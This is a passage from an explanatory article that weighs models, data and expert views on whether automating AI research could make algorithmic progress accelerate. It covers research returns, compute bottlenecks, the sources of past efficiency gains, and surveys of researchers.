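The limit also moves. In the same paper's model, the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks as technology improves. If that share falls from 20% to 10%, Amdahl's limit doubles from 5 to 10. Much of the disagreement about automated research is about what happens to this share. CSET found that participants at its workshop easily talked past one another because they had different pictures in mind, and its report describes four:

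- **Explosion:** AI does a growing share of the work, and productivity rises 10-fold, then 100-fold, then 1,000-fold.
- **Fizzle:** AI does a growing share, but the extra research yields too little to drive the next round.
- **Amdahl's law:** Some tasks, such as devising whole research programmes or running data centres, stay with people and hold back everything else.
- **Expanding pie:** Progress keeps requiring new kinds of human work that AI can't yet do.

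All four are compatible with the rise in the share of Anthropic's research that Claude "leads", from under 1% to 26%. They differ mainly on what happens later, when only the hardest tasks are left.

### When progress feeds on itself

Amdahl's law describes a one-off gain, but recursive self-improvement requires each gain to help produce the next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out when that happens, starting from the economist Charles Jones's standard model of innovation.

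Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less training compute to reach a given level of capability. For example, the time it takes to train a model to GPT-2's level fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. If R is research effort, the growth rate of A is proportional to

R^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the rate of progress. The exponent β measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find as A rises. When people do all the research, R has to keep growing for progress to stay steady.

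Now suppose that AI does all the research. When models become more efficient, the same chips can run more AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to

A^(λ − β)

and progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, each doubling of A makes growth about 15% faster. If the values are the other way round, each doubling makes it about 13% slower. In this model, the explosion that Good predicted might not follow even if AI did every research task.

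The ratio λ/β is called the return to research, r. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. They calculate that progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half if r stayed in this range after full automation and nothing else limited progress. They acknowledge that the estimates rely on limited data and simplified assumptions.

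Progress is less likely to accelerate if only the engineering is automated, because research effort (R) then grows more slowly than efficiency (A). If R grows in proportion to A^φ, progress accelerates only if φ is greater than 1/r. With an r of 1.2, φ has to exceed 0.83, so research effort has to rise almost as fast as efficiency. With an r of 1.9, a φ of 0.53 is enough.

Agents may also face steeper diminishing returns than people. In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents quickly found cheap ways to speed up NanoGPT training, but their progress more or less stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Spending on human labour kept producing gains for longer. However, METR's curve for agents comes from a single run, and Claude Fable 5 was still finding improvements after days of work in Prime Intellect's contest, which counted training steps instead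 of time.

### Whether experiments run out of compute

Agents can write the code for a thousand experiments, but laboratories still need enough chips to run them. Experiments already use most of the research compute at large laboratories. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs used the rest.

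The question is how far extra labour, human or artificial, can replace compute. Suppose both start at 1 and matter equally, so that research effort is

R = [½L^ρ + ½K^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where L is labour, K is compute for experiments, and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between them. The table shows how much research effort rises when labour grows and compute doesn't.

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour |
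|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |

A laboratory with a thousand times as many researchers could therefore be hundreds of times as productive, or no more productive at all.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ for AI laboratories in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their baseline model, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so AI could speed up research without much more compute. But in their second model, which accounts for frontier experiments needing more compute as AI models grow, σ is about 0, so extra labour alone does little to speed up research. Their data on wages and research compute were limited, and Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive.

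Chan and colleagues, who include Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, also consider the evidence mixed. They agree that a software-driven explosion looks impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they doubt that this is necessary. Researchers already predict the results of large runs from very small ones, and better methods could extend this. The dispute is therefore largely about whether results from small experiments hold at larger scales, a question that also leaves the value of agent-designed architectures uncertain.

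OpenAI's shifts of GPUs in August suggest that compute is scarce today, but that doesn't show how much a laboratory could achieve if it had far more labour and had to economise on chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest testing this by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

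If compute were the bottleneck, the pace of research would depend on the pace of chip production, however fast the agents became. Progress would still continue, since the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.

Training time is another limit. According to Chan and colleagues, frontier training runs can take three months or more, so developers can complete only about four in a row each year. They could partly avoid this limit by repeatedly improving the same model through post-training, and agents can already post-train small models fairly well.

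### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues combine these pieces into a rough test of whether AI progress already sustains its own acceleration, meaning that it would keep speeding up even if staff and compute stopped growing. They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI). The condition is

r × (extra research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of ln A) > 1

They set r to 1 because efficiency and research effort have both been growing roughly threefold a year. They estimate from the relationship between training compute and ECI scores that multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 (raising ln A by 1) adds 6.5 points. Each point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

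They then compare this threshold with recent experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model of early 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's engineers later reported being about four times as productive with Claude. Spread evenly over 16 points, this is

ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09

or about 9% per point. The researchers conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. They regard the fourfold figure as very likely too high, and faster staff wouldn't raise total research effort by as much, because research also needs compute. Both corrections would lower the 9%.

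To reach the threshold over those 16 points, Claude would have had to raise research effort about 12-fold. This happens to match the productivity gain reported in Anthropic's Slack polls, which METR considered very weak evidence. Even if accurate, the reported gain would fall slightly short of the threshold if the internal model the polls were about scores higher than Opus 4.8, as it presumably does.

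The conclusion is much more sensitive to r. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast efficiency grows, and substituting each into their formula while holding the other values fixed changes the threshold a lot.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | r | Research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, frontier models) | 0.83 | 18% |
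| 3-fold (the value they used) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (pretraining and post-training) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold (pretraining and post-training) | 2.10 | 7% |

With tenfold growth, the 9% is already above the threshold. But research effort may also be growing faster than the researchers assumed, which would lower r again. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is now growing tenfold a year while efficiency still grows threefold, the threshold rises to 32%. "Not currently strong enough" is a sensible central guess, but the available data can't rule out "strong enough".

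The calculation also leaves out economic feedback. Better models bring in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, which produce better models. In the researchers' fuller model, these economic loops add to the technical one and could push it past the threshold, though they work more slowly.

METR found that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before. This is consistent with the verdict, because automating a large block of engineering can speed up progress once, as in Amdahl's law, without making it accelerate further. The doubling is also uncertain, since Anthropic itself found no sustained doubling attributable to AI in September.

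### Where past efficiency gains came from

A single number for efficiency doesn't show which improvements AI can make. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making finished models run faster, and less where it takes many, as with new architectures. So it matters how much of past progress came from architecture.

Earlier research estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. To investigate where this gain came from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed well-known improvements, such as better activation functions, normalisation and optimisers, from a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of these improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor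 of two.

They then trained Transformers and LSTMs at several sizes. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach one level of loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one, so its advantage grew with scale. The trend implies a factor of about 77 at the amounts of compute typical of 2017.

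Extending the trend to 2023 gives the breakdown below. Each share is a ratio of logarithms because the gains multiply. For example, the Transformer's share is ln 352 / ln 3,360.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| A better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Smaller improvements combined | 2.6-fold | 12% |
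| All of these | About 3,360-fold | 100% |

DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study found the better balance: developers should increase the amount of data as fast as the number of weights. This rule and the Transformer together account for 88% of the total. Not all of that 88% comes from architecture, because the Chinchilla rule is a method for choosing the amount of data and the number of weights.

The breakdown depends on a long extrapolation from experiments in which the largest Transformer had 29 million weights. The researchers acknowledge that LSTMs might scale better if people tuned them as carefully as they have tuned Transformers. The two big changes still account for most of the gain when the measured difference in scaling is 25% larger or smaller. The study covers only pretraining and stops in 2023, so it leaves out most of the work on reinforcement learning and reasoning models.

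If this history is a guide, automating everything except architecture design would leave out the largest source of past gains. Agents have designed some architectures, such as CFDN, but none so far is an advance comparable to the move from LSTMs to Transformers.

Small experiments could also lead agents to overlook the most valuable changes. At the scales tested in the study that preceded Chinchilla, the old and new ways of balancing training data and model size worked about equally well. The new way's advantage appeared only in larger models, so an agent restricted to small ones would have had little reason to prefer it.

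A possible reply is that researchers found improvements that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if compute stopped growing, people or agents might look instead for algorithms that make better use of small training runs. Progress could then continue, but nobody knows how many such algorithms exist.

### Whether small gains add up

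There is a good case that progress can speed up a lot without a new architecture. Efficiency gains multiply, so their logarithms add. Suppose architecture provides 72% of each year's progress in log terms and everything else provides 28%. If agents make everything else ten times faster, total progress goes at

0.72 + 10 × 0.28 ≈ 3.5

times its old rate, even though architecture improves no faster than before. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up 28% of the work tenfold would make the whole only about 1.3 times faster. The difference is that Amdahl's law describes steps that a project has to complete in turn, while a faster kernel or a cleaner dataset helps whether or not anyone has found a better architecture.

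The faster pace lasts only while there are small improvements left to find. In Gundlach and colleagues' accounting, the smaller improvements from 2012 to 2023 came to a factor of 2.6. Agents working ten times as fast would find a similar set in about a year. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". Some improvements also have a limit. For example, a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

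Small gains can also overlap, so that changes achieve less together than their individual effects suggest. The changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, including the switch from LSTMs, gave a combined 7.9-fold gain at small scale, while multiplying their individual effects predicts 21.7-fold. The roughly 20 changes that Karpathy's autoresearch found together cut training time by just 11%.

But the supply may be much larger than 2.6-fold. The earlier estimate of 22,000 is 6.5 times Gundlach and colleagues' total, and they suggest that many small, unmeasured innovations could explain part of the gap, along with data and tokenisers. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a long series of mostly borrowed ideas made training about 31 times faster. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated that improvements of all kinds, including tweaks to architecture, make a single laboratory's compute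 about four times as effective each year. The policy writer Dean Ball cites this estimate in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* as the optimists' answer to diminishing returns.

Estimates like Amodei's are hard to interpret because measured progress depends on which baseline model is used. In Gundlach and colleagues' calculation, a series of increasingly large modern Transformers gains 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs. The series gains nothing relative to a plain Transformer of the same size, because all the growth comes from using more compute. Agents would not speed up that kind of progress unless they also helped obtain more chips.

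Engineering gains can add up quickly for a while, so AI progress could speed up even without new architectures. The lack of new architectures is a better reason to doubt that the speed-up will last for many years than to doubt that it will happen.

### What experts expect

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, is very confident that AI will keep getting better at engineering, but he sees little evidence that it can produce the rare insights that change a field. He still gives about a 60% chance that some AI system could autonomously build its own successor by the end of 2028, so he apparently expects either that AI will produce such insights or that building a successor won't require many of them.

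Ball assumes substantial automation and asks what it will change. AI might only progress faster within the current paradigm, which he considers the bearish scenario and thinks many people would barely notice. Or automated research might change what AI is and how AI companies compete. He says nobody knows which will happen. One of his starting assumptions, that a great deal of AI research is essentially software engineering, favours automation. Someone who thinks choosing the right question is most of a researcher's job would reject that assumption.

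*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 people, mostly from frontier companies and universities, in August and September 2025. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought AI could already generate plenty of ideas and that the difficulty was telling good ones from bad. Eleven mentioned compute as a possible limit, and five mentioned data.

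Most interviewees at frontier companies saw a fairly clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Neither group is clearly the better judge. Company researchers see unreleased models and have watched earlier predictions of failure turn out wrong, but their employers need to impress investors, and people who believe in fast progress are more likely to work there. Academics face the opposite pressure. One interviewee said that talking about an intelligence explosion could make a researcher look like a crackpot.

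Outside forecasters were more cautious. In a 2025 METR study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute, which combines chips and algorithms, would grow three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on other questions, gave a median of 8%. These forecasts predate the coding agents of 2026.

In their October paper for the research institute RAND, Sarma and colleagues decline to estimate the speed-up. They point out that no frontier lab systematically reports how much of its research is automated, how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments, or how many improvements began as an AI's idea.

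None of these sources is a representative survey, and they don't all ask about the same thing.

| Source | Whose views | What they discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Field and colleagues | 25 of 182 invited researchers, found through relevant papers, workshops and personal contacts | AI that contributes meaningfully to frontier models, and explosions that no longer need people |
| CSET | Guests at a closed workshop in July 2025, from companies, government, universities and civil society | Any use of AI that speeds up AI research |
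| Chan and colleagues | 22 co-authors, some of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | Progress that squeezes years of advances into months or less |
| Sarma and colleagues | Four authors at RAND | AI systems that contribute to their own improvement |

Only about one in seven of the researchers Field and colleagues invited took part, and those who find the topic silly were probably less likely to accept. Definitions of an intelligence explosion also vary, so two people could agree that one is likely but expect very different futures. The interviewers defined it partly as "exponential growth in AI capabilities", but in Cunningham and colleagues' model, exponential growth is steady growth, and an explosion means that capabilities become infinite in a finite time.

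CSET's participants reached no consensus on whether progress was more likely to accelerate or level off, and CSET doubts that new data will settle the matter. People who expect fast progress can blame poor software tools when AI fails at something simple, such as using a mouse and keyboard, while people who expect slow progress can respond to each newly automated set of tasks by saying those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check. One of CSET's recommended indicators bears directly on this dispute. It tracks whether researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work as AI takes over the old ones.
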